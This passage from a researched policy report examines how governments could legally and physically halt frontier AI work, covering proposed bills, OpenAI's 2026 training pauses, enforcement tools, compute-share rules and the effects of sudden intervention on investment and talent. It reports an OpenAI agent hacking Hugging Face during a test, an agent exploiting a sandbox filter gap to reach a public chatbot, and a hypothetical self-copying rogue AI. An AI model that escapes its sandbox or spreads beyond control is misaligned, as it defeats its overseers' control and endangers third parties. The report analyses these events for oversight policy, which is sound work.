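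| Amodei's plan, June 2026 | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Government, after outside tests | Release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Development |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Risky training, or a much stronger model | Government, with evaluators inside companies | Training and internal use |

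The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. The bill defines loss of control as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and caused a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

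The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). This requirement is sensible because an order is of little use if nobody can carry it out. But people usually can't identify a loss of control until a model misbehaves, so the bill is better suited to stopping an accident in progress than to restraining a dangerous model that has not yet misbehaved.

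Amodei's June plan would let the government intervene earlier. It is modelled on aviation, where an airliner must pass safety tests before it carries passengers. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

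A developer could comply with that plan and still use a dangerous model internally to build a more dangerous one. In November Amodei went further and proposed letting the government block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, roughly half to four fifths of a doubling time, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Evaluators inside the company could use the wait to look for problems. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

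Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development, permanently outlaw superintelligent systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the broadest of these proposals, and it would apply even if no official had noticed a particular danger. But a permanent ban needs a precise definition of what it forbids, and critics argue that the bill's list of precursor traits would already cover some of today's AI. By November Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that improves itself.

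A more modest Senate bill, which opponents blocked in September, would have given the government 45 days of access to models. Access would have helped officials notice a danger, but they would still have needed a separate power to act on it.

A new law would also have to settle how companies can appeal. Unless it set different rules, a developer could usually challenge an agency's order in federal court and ask a judge to suspend it at once, as Lin did in March. A deadline for the court to rule, perhaps two weeks, would protect companies from a mistaken order better than a slow appeal would, and the government would quickly learn whether a halt would last.

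None of these proposals has become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which could revive legislation that has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

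The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. The White House accord of September 2026 and the August testing framework both depend on developers' consent. Officials can start such arrangements without waiting for Congress, and companies can agree to things that no current statute requires. But if a developer found the accord too burdensome and withdrew, officials would have only their existing legal powers.

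### Should governments hold such powers permanently?

Aviation offers the best argument for a standing power. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft within three days. It already had the legal authority to do so, and airlines knew whom to obey. The grounding lasted 20 months, far longer than any AI measure so far. The case also shows two weaknesses. The United States acted two days after China, and Boeing kept building the planes until January 2020 because the order covered only flying.

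The main argument against a standing power is that officials might use it for other purposes. In the Pentagon dispute, by Lin's account, the government tried to cripple a company because it had publicly defended two safety limits. An administration that could block training might demand that a developer remove such limits, or change what its models say about politics. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. If they are right, political use of these powers would also make it harder for a government to learn about real dangers.

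However, officials did all this without a standing power. They used procurement law against Anthropic in March and export law in June, and in both cases the company had little idea what standard it had to meet. A statute with a narrow trigger, written reasons and fast court review would probably be harder to abuse than either. But an administration that disliked the new limits could still use the older laws, and judges who defer to the government on national security might do so under the new statute too. The safeguards therefore matter more than whether the power exists, yet most public descriptions of these proposals cover them in much less detail than the triggers.

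David Sacks, Trump's adviser, attacked Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Testing and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic's staff would be among the few people able to advise on the standards. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for independent experts to write the tests. But a compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, and the plan would also restrict Anthropic, which depends on its own models to build their successors. Sacks's charge is a reason for caution about the plan's details, but a weaker argument against the risk itself.

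Others want the government to build expertise now and regulate later. Amodei held a similar view until recently. He wrote that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were still so unclear that detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones, so Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws. Amodei thinks there is no longer a case for waiting, because Mythos's ability to find software flaws showed that a predicted danger was real.

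There is a strong case for building the government's capacity to test AI models, even without a strong case for delaying their release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed framework for compulsory tests before release and noted that the government's testers could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The effectiveness of the requirement would therefore be limited by the testing agency's staff and tools. The institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the testing itself instead of waiting for a new industry of private assessors. The government could start hiring testers now, under the voluntary accord, and they would be just as useful if Congress later gave them the power to stop a model.

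## What a halt order can physically reach

Once a government has settled its legal authority to halt a frontier developer's work, stopping the machines takes very little time. The company's executives and lawyers pass the order to the engineers who run its computers. A large training run is a single job spread over thousands of chips, and an engineer can end it with a few commands. If the engineers refuse, the owner of the data centre can disconnect the developer or cut the power. Officials would find it much harder to confirm that the right machines had stopped and that nobody had moved the work elsewhere.

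### Six possible targets

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates.

| Target | Who outside the company can see it | Who has to act | How soon it could stop | How it could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Anyone | The developer and any cloud company that resells the model | Hours | Customers switch to a rival's model |
| Internal use | Nobody without the company's logs | The developer's staff | Hours | On a few chips, wherever a copy of the weights exists |
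| Large training runs | Anyone can find the site, but not tell what it is doing | Engineers or the data centre's owner | Hours | From the last saved copy, on another large cluster |
| Smaller experiments | Almost nobody | Many separate research teams | Hours for all of them, weeks for a selection | On rented chips or a small private cluster |
| Stored weights | Nobody | Everyone who holds a copy | No certain end | From any copy that remains |
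| Researchers' knowledge | Employers are visible, ideas are not | The researchers themselves | Never, though a ban can slow its use | At a new employer or abroad |

Public access is the easiest target to stop and to check, as the June order showed.

Internal use is much harder to check, partly because running a trained model (inference) takes so little hardware. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials would have to rely on the company's access logs, but a few employees could keep a copy running on unlogged machines.

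Only a few sites can host a large training run, and they are generally big enough to find by satellite. But from outside, a site that is training a model looks much like one that is serving customers. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so it can stop at short notice, lose little work and continue later from the last checkpoint. A short halt is therefore easy to obey, but a company with access to another large cluster could also easily evade it by continuing the run there.

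Smaller experiments matter because researchers use them to find better algorithms. A company could switch off all its research clusters within hours, but that would stop its safety tests too. If the order exempts some experiments, someone first has to decide which ones qualify.

Model weights are computer files. For the best open-weight models, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips. A company can delete every copy it knows about, but nobody has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that none are left. At best, an order can restrict access to the weights.

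A halt order cannot remove what researchers know. A government could ban certain kinds of research, track the people who can do it, and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so a secret project that hired many of them would probably attract attention. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and tracking people would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

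### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026, and these pauses are the best evidence so far of how quickly a developer can do so. After one of its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This pause covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post came out, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

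Restarting took longer than stopping. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, prioritizing safety research. A significant number were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the security work had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. It also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitored.

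The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent being trained on search tasks found a gap in the filters around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster, summarises OpenAI's technical account. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. That is slower than OpenAI's August rules seem to require. Under those rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. This alert may have ranked lower, or staff may have paused the run some time before ending it.

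OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept working normally. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more measures to keep the model to its assigned task, rather than restart the one in which the escape had happened. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off public access while training continued.

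Accounts of the pause differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, describes both episodes as halts to development, but OpenAI's account of the first is considerably narrower. Condon also places the second decision on or just after Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which is correct only if the pause began on the day of the escape. Counted from the announcement, the pause lasted about six days. Either way, it lasted no more than a tenth of one 110-day doubling.

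News of the restart took even longer to come out. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the restart date Radar Digital gives. If that date is right, OpenAI spent those weeks training its most capable models again while many people outside the company presumably thought it had stopped.

The two pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt frontier training within hours and cope with an interruption of days or weeks. They are weaker evidence about a government order, because OpenAI's staff had found the problem themselves and wanted to fix it, and OpenAI decided what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI has said it expects to pause again. In late November, *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence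 becomes relative to people. But the essay gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement, as Michael Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

### What officials would need to enforce a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures that governments might use and grades how ready the technology is for each. Fifteen get a high grade, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Twelve get a medium grade because using them in practice would take significant work, and eight get a low grade because they lack even a working prototype.

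| Group | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres; watching them continuously | Moving chips into registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip factories | Spotting new factories; confirming that one has shut down | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Confirming that new chips contain control features |
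| Monitoring compute | Setting compute thresholds; controls at the data centre, such as kill switches | Setting capability thresholds; choosing which sites to watch; chips that run models but can't train them well | Monitoring through features of the chip or through software; restricting consumer chips |
| Other monitoring | Compulsory reports; outside tests; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety and security inspections; resident auditors | Automated auditors |
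| Limiting spread | Restricting who can use a model; limiting open-weight releases | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist further training |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing models not to help with banned research | Defining what to ban; monitoring research | None |

The paper distinguishes between government restrictions on training, inference and post-training, which means further training of a finished model. Restrictions on inference and post-training matter mainly once somebody has built a dangerous model.

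Officials could do much of this with ordinary methods. An American agency could confirm that a training run had stopped by sending inspectors to the data centre, reading the records of what the chips had been doing, and protecting employees who reported cheating. The low grades matter more for a long halt that lets harmless computing continue, because inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from prohibited work, ideally without reading customers' data. Without good tools for this, a government might have to switch off many chips doing harmless work.

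A high readiness grade also doesn't mean that any government has the measure in place. The United States tracks some chip exports and tests some models, but the tests depend on the developers' consent. METR has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, so a developer can admit outsiders, but METR has no power to stop anything. The grades are preliminary estimates from 2025. A year later, *The Closing Window* still described chip monitoring as early work that had to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

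An emergency could call for harsher methods. The 2025 paper considers a rogue AI system that copies itself from computer to computer. Authorities could shut it down fairly easily if it had only reached a few data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, they might have to consider switching off parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. According to the paper, even these measures might not work.

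### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* describes fifteen ways in which restraint could become harder or impossible. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, and the development, public release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. This paper and the 2025 one come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that supports an international halt, so some scepticism about the urgency is reasonable. The fifteen ways also differ greatly in strength.

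The spread of hardware is probably the weakest obstacle for now, at least to a halt within one country. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips. An article in Just Security calls this supply chain a chokepoint that governments can "actually grip", though it also says that technology eventually spreads beyond any chokepoint. Smuggled chips leave few records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. But it is hard to train a frontier model on scattered chips, because they have to exchange data constantly during training.

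Distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites, could make a halt order harder to enforce. Frontier developers and smaller groups are already publishing research on how to do it efficiently. A government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns. Both would intrude on many more people, and a competent group might still avoid detection.

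Better algorithms are a more serious problem because nobody can take them back. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor that estimates put between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. After two years at the lower rate, it would take about 11,000, which would still need a large data centre. At the higher rate, it would take about 28, which would fit in a small room. Monitoring large sites would still work in the first case but be nearly useless in the second.

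Over a single 110-day period, the same estimates imply a reduction of only about 1.4 to 3.4 times, so better algorithms are a much smaller threat to a short halt. The paper acknowledges this and argues that governments would need to restrict research only if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. A halt that covered experiments would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The paper barely discusses this effect, which makes the pathway look somewhat stronger than it is.

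The release of a dangerous model would be the hardest step to undo. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, authorities would have to watch every small cluster that could run them. Even if the model were never released, its developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. This problem is most serious for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, since one copy might be enough. It is less serious for models that are dangerous because they can automate AI research. A few chips can run one copy, but fast progress would probably take many copies and a lot of compute for experiments, and authorities could find an operation of that size more easily.

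The paper's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very broad. It includes any model that people could modify to help substantially in building a directly harmful one, and nobody knows how to measure exactly when a model reaches that point. The paper concludes that governments should act early, by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and requiring developers to report new capabilities.

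These preparations also carry risks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or cause a backlash without making anyone safer. It still concludes that governments should try hard to be able to restrain AI. Inspections and reports would be a small burden compared with a halt, so one can support them without accepting every pathway.

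### Slowing development by dividing up compute

A government could also let companies keep their chips but control how they use them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a response by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to the employees' appeal of July 2026, proposes minimum shares of compute for particular uses. For example, a developer might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable.

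The developer would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of the code. This requirement is meant to help inspectors, who would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research because much research improves both and a company knows far more about its own work than they do. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would have to give the improvements to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

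Publication may, however, lead companies to keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent, allowing some exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the rules work.

Serving customers could also become a loophole. A developer might sell computing time to a friendly company, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check that they comply.

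A minimum safety share slows progress by less than it cuts compute for capability research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for research, not counting what it uses to serve customers, and raises the safety share from 10 to 50 per cent. Its compute for capability research falls from 90 units to 50, a cut of 44 per cent. Progress would fall by 44 per cent only if every unit were equally useful, but a company that has to cut experiments will drop the least promising ones first. The table uses illustrative assumptions to show how much smaller the slowdown could be.

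| Assumption | Useful capability compute | Fall in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to compute | From 90 to 50 units | 44 per cent |
| Progress grows with the square root of compute | From 90 to 50 units | 25 per cent |
| Square root, and a fifth of safety compute also improves capability | From 92 to 60 units | 19 per cent |

The company's total compute will probably grow as well. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Bogaart and colleagues found for new AI compute worldwide, the company will have 180 units after about eight months. Half of that is 90 units, as much as it used for capability research before the rule. The company would still be behind where it would have been without the rule, but it would be advancing at least as fast as when the rule began.

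The rule could also slow a company by more than the table suggests. If its next model needs 60 units for three months, training it with 50 would take at least 3.6 months, even if the company cancelled every other experiment. Its researchers would have no compute for new ideas in the meantime. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect would be larger, so the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the shares as it learns.

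The same group suggests two other ways to slow development. One is to limit companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, which would have the most effect if AI were greatly speeding up that research. The other is to have independent assessors estimate the danger each company poses and the government set a maximum, such as a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this second system the best in principle because it rewards companies for becoming safer. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on research compute for a similar reason. But a hostile official could manipulate a risk estimate much more easily than a fixed share of compute that applies to every developer.

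For an immediate pause, the AI Futures Project would have companies use their chips only to serve customers and leave any spare chips idle. It thinks the US government could require this today with little preparation. OpenAI's pauses partly support this claim, since customers kept their service while training stopped. They don't show that auditors could enforce such an order, and a company that expected one could produce training data in advance.

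Progress could also speed up again when the pause ends. During a year-long pause, researchers would think of new methods they could not test, and new data centres would open. At the same growth rate, a company would restart with those methods and 2.5 times as much compute, so it might recover part of the lost time within months. A government could reduce this rebound by raising, in steps, the share of compute allowed for capability research.

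## What sudden intervention does to investment and talent

A halt costs a company money while it lasts, and it can change what investors and researchers do for years afterwards. Anyone considering paying for a data centre has to guess what the government might do over the next decade, and a government that has stopped one company overnight could do it again.

### Why investors doubt a powerful government's promises

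The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. Lenders had little reason to trust a king's promise to behave better, because he could break it. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the same rule has different economic effects when the ruler can easily revise it. To attract investment, a ruler needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the ruler would suffer for breaking it or couldn't break it.

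North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that lenders had more reason to trust the English government after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament took control of taxes and the king could no longer change the terms of a loan alone. The government could then borrow far more, and the interest it paid on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent by the late 1730s. But Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and even rose. Wars and political instability moved interest rates for much of the eighteenth century. So legal limits on a government may help, but investors can take a generation to trust them.

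Investors demand much lower returns when they know that the damage from government intervention has a limit. Suppose they want to earn an average of 10 per cent a year. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will close the business and they will lose everything, the business has to earn 15.8 per cent in a normal year to make up for it. If the chance of intervention is the same but the worst the government can do is impose a short halt that costs investors a tenth of that year's proceeds, 10.6 per cent is enough.

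### The cost of a rule and the cost of not knowing the next one

A company can estimate what a known rule will cost. Alibaba could work out roughly how much business it would lose if it had to stop demanding exclusive contracts. The cost of a future rule is much harder to estimate, because investors have to allow for bad outcomes that may never happen.

*The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) is an event study that compares movements in Alibaba's share price around regulatory announcements with what the wider market's movement would predict. After SAMR, China's competition authority, announced its investigation in December 2020, the shares fell by 9 to 18 per cent more than predicted in Hong Kong and by 8 to 14 per cent more in New York, depending on the measurement. When SAMR imposed its record fine the following April, the shares rose by as much as 7 per cent more than predicted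 in Hong Kong and 9 per cent more in New York.

A fine normally lowers a company's share price, but Khoo and colleagues think investors were relieved to learn the size of this one. They had feared something worse because Chinese law gave little guidance on how SAMR would calculate a penalty. The fine equalled only 4.2 per cent of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements, which implies a loss of about $66 billion. Comparable figures are 16 per cent in the European Union and 13 per cent in the United States.

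The first fall probably overstates the effect of the antitrust case, because financial regulators announced on the same day that they would summon Ant, Alibaba's affiliate. Khoo and colleagues built a "synthetic Alibaba" from similar companies and estimated that the case also cut Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7 to 9 per cent.

*Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in share prices from 2010 to 2022. Chinese platforms lost value when an investigation began and gained when it ended, while American and European actions had only minor effects on American platforms. Zhao, who co-wrote the study, suggests in *Regulating big tech in China* that investors hardly react at the start of Western cases because they take so long and their outcomes are so uncertain. The same slow procedure makes antitrust law nearly useless in an emergency.

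### More than a trillion dollars of lost market value

The best-known figures for the cost of China's campaign are much larger. Yu and Vishnoi (2021), in *As China’s tech crackdown widens*, put the combined loss of China's technology giants at $823 billion from their peaks in February 2021 to early July. Inquirer Business' *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023) counted losses of about $1.1 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com between November 2020 and July 2023, with share prices falling 40 to 71 per cent.

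The campaign caused only part of these falls. The pandemic had made internet shares unusually expensive by February 2021. The property developer Evergrande defaulted that December, Shanghai went into lockdown the following spring, and rising American interest rates hurt technology shares almost everywhere in 2022.

One day's trading suggests that investors' fear of further rules was still a large part of the problem. An index of Chinese internet companies listed in the United States fell by 52 per cent between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022, according to Zhao. On 16 March a committee under Vice Premier Liu He promised to make regulation more predictable and to support the markets, and Hong Kong's main technology index rose by 22 per cent. The committee had not repealed any rules. But it had also promised help for property companies and for listings abroad, so the rise was not entirely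 a response to technology policy.

### Did new companies disappear?

In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported a collapse in the number of new Chinese start-ups, and an executive in Beijing told the newspaper that the whole industry had died. Its figures, which came from the data company IT Juzi and were repeated by Fortune (2024), show 51,302 new companies in 2018, 1,202 in 2023, and 260 in 2024 by the time of the report.

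IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, rejected this use of the data within days. *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) quotes him as saying that the company records only selected start-ups and often adds new ones late. The founder of another data company, Li Jinxiang, counted about 10 million new companies in 2023, 48 per cent more than in 2018. Yicai, which published Xu's article, belongs to a state media group and had reason to prefer good news, but independent research supports Wen's point about coverage. Over the same two years, researchers found 7,484 new companies in IT Juzi's database and 19,196 in a rival one.

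Li's figure of 10 million is no better as a measure of innovation, since it must include many shops and restaurants. Li also gives a more useful figure, the number of companies that received private equity investment. It was 12,666 in 2023, 36 per cent lower than in 2018. That is a serious decline, but far smaller than 98 per cent.

Venture capital investment in China fell too, dropping 32 per cent in 2024 to $33 billion, less than a fifth of the American total, according to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*. In 2020 China's venture market was one and a half times the size of Europe's, but by 2024 it was only two thirds as large. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who wrote the article, blames the crackdown, weak growth and America's trade and technology restrictions, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

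### The best estimate of the campaign's own effect

To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers need to compare industries that faced the same pandemic and economy but different rules. Rong, Sokol and colleagues published such a comparison in 2025 as *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, and they describe it in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. The comparison covers the year before and the year after China's antitrust guidelines for online platforms took effect on 7 February 2021.

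Researchers compared 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence with 127 others. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the affected industries were 22.66 per cent lower, and the number of new companies 17.37 per cent lower, than expected from the trend in the other industries. Most of the difference came from early funding rounds. Founders also moved away from business models that resembled those of the big platforms.

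*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, a 2023 draft, reports averages that show where the gap came from. It counts each investor in a funding round separately and excludes investments by the six platforms.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, affected industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10 per cent |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35 per cent |
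| New companies, affected industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51 per cent |
| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33 per cent |

Investment in the affected industries fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Most of the gap opened because investment elsewhere grew. If some investors moved their money from the affected industries to the comparison group, the method counts each move twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. The 22.66 per cent is therefore a good measure of how much less attractive the platform industries became, but it probably overstates the loss to the Chinese economy as a whole.

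Rong and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they dropped the education industries, which the tutoring ban had hit, and when they compared the platform industries only with similar ones. They also labelled 41 industries at random as platform industries, repeated this 500 times, and found an average effect close to zero. They could not fully rule out that shopping and entertainment apps were due for a slump after their pandemic boom. The campaign had begun three months before the guidelines, so the "before" year already includes some of its effects.

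Regulation can deter investors even when it isn't sudden. China passed a cybersecurity law in 2016 and began to enforce it in 2017, giving companies about seven months' notice. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found that the law still reduced venture investment substantially.

### The strong AI companies that followed

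China could still fund new technology after the crackdown. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, within a year or so of the campaign's end, and now make some of the world's best open-weight models. In the second quarter of 2026 Chinese companies raised $35.1 billion of venture capital, the most in any quarter since 2021, according to KPMG (2026). DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion of that, and the four largest AI rounds made up more than 40 per cent of the total.

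Fear alone does not explain the timing of AI investment either. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) reports that venture investment in Chinese AI companies rose from $16.5 billion in 2020 to a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021, when the campaign was at its height. It fell to $7.8 billion in 2023, after Beijing had eased the pressure, and was $10.5 billion in 2025. Venture funding also fell in America and Europe in 2022 and 2023, as interest rates rose. American limits on investment in Chinese AI, which President Biden announced in August 2023 and which took effect in January 2025, came too late to explain the first part of the decline but may help explain the slow recovery.

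Investment has moved out of consumer apps and into harder technology, and some people conclude that the campaign pushed both money and engineers that way, as Beijing intended. Tng and George find that AI investment in social and platform software has largely disappeared, while chips, computing hardware and business software attract a larger share of the total. According to Xu, advanced manufacturing and new energy accounted for 35 per cent of the companies that raised money in 2023, three times their share in 2018. Engineers who lost jobs at tutoring and shopping companies may have moved too, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

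It is harder to credit the campaign with the results. ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI in late 2022, including in countries that had never punished an internet company. DeepSeek's early money came mainly from its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba led Moonshot's first very large funding round. If Beijing had weakened Alibaba much further, Moonshot would have had one fewer rich backer.

The state has also replaced some of the investors who left. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, and a national AI fund joined DeepSeek's 2026 round. This keeps favoured companies funded, but it may hurt others. Isabelle Zhang, writing for Oxford Law Blogs, studied 280 Chinese cities over 20 years. She found that government venture funds increased early-stage investment but seemed to reduce the total number of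 new companies, because capital crowded into the industries the government had chosen.

Beijing's sudden interventions did lasting damage to the industries it was willing to sacrifice, but much less to an industry it clearly wanted to succeed. Unlike those interventions, a halt to frontier AI would teach investors that the favoured industry was not safe from intervention either.

### Researchers can leave, if the government lets them

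Researchers face the same problem as investors, but with their careers at stake. A halt of a few weeks is an annoyance, but a scientist who expects one every year might prefer to work in another country.

The most detailed public data on where leading AI researchers work come from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. It covers researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 42 per cent of the top fifth of researchers worked in the United States, down from 59 per cent in 2019, and 28 per cent worked in China, up from 11 per cent. In the same group, 47 per cent had earned their first degrees in China. At American institutions, researchers with Chinese first degrees (38 per cent) slightly outnumbered those with American ones (37 per cent).

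These figures are four years old, and they undercount companies that have stopped publishing research. They also show China's share growing fastest while Beijing was disciplining its internet companies, so the campaign did not cause a visible flight of AI researchers. Those who had already settled in America mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

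Since early 2026, Beijing has required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The requirement is not a general travel ban, and nobody outside the government knows how many people it covers.

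A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September lets authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules and endangered the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. That could leave researchers unsure what the rules will prohibit next.

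Travel limits may keep current experts in China but discourage future ones from staying. Bloomberg's report, as summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, suggests that ambitious people may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A student who expects to lose the right to travel after joining DeepSeek has a reason to go abroad before becoming important enough to restrict. No published data yet show whether this is happening. The limits would also make a halt in China less damaging, because researchers whose work had stopped could not easily take it to a foreign competitor.

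The United States has the opposite problem, since its frontier developers depend on people born elsewhere. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions to bring in workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. A large AI company can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies responded to earlier H-1B limits by hiring more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China.

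The deemed-export rules add a different risk, because they can affect people who already have a visa and a job. They normally exempt permanent residents, but an engineer on a temporary visa may need a licence, depending on nationality. If officials regularly barred foreign staff from their employers' models, as the June 2026 order briefly did at Anthropic, developers would have good reason to hire fewer foreigners or open laboratories abroad. Either choice would slow American research, and a foreign laboratory would also put some of the work beyond the reach of an American halt.

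### What the June order did to American investment

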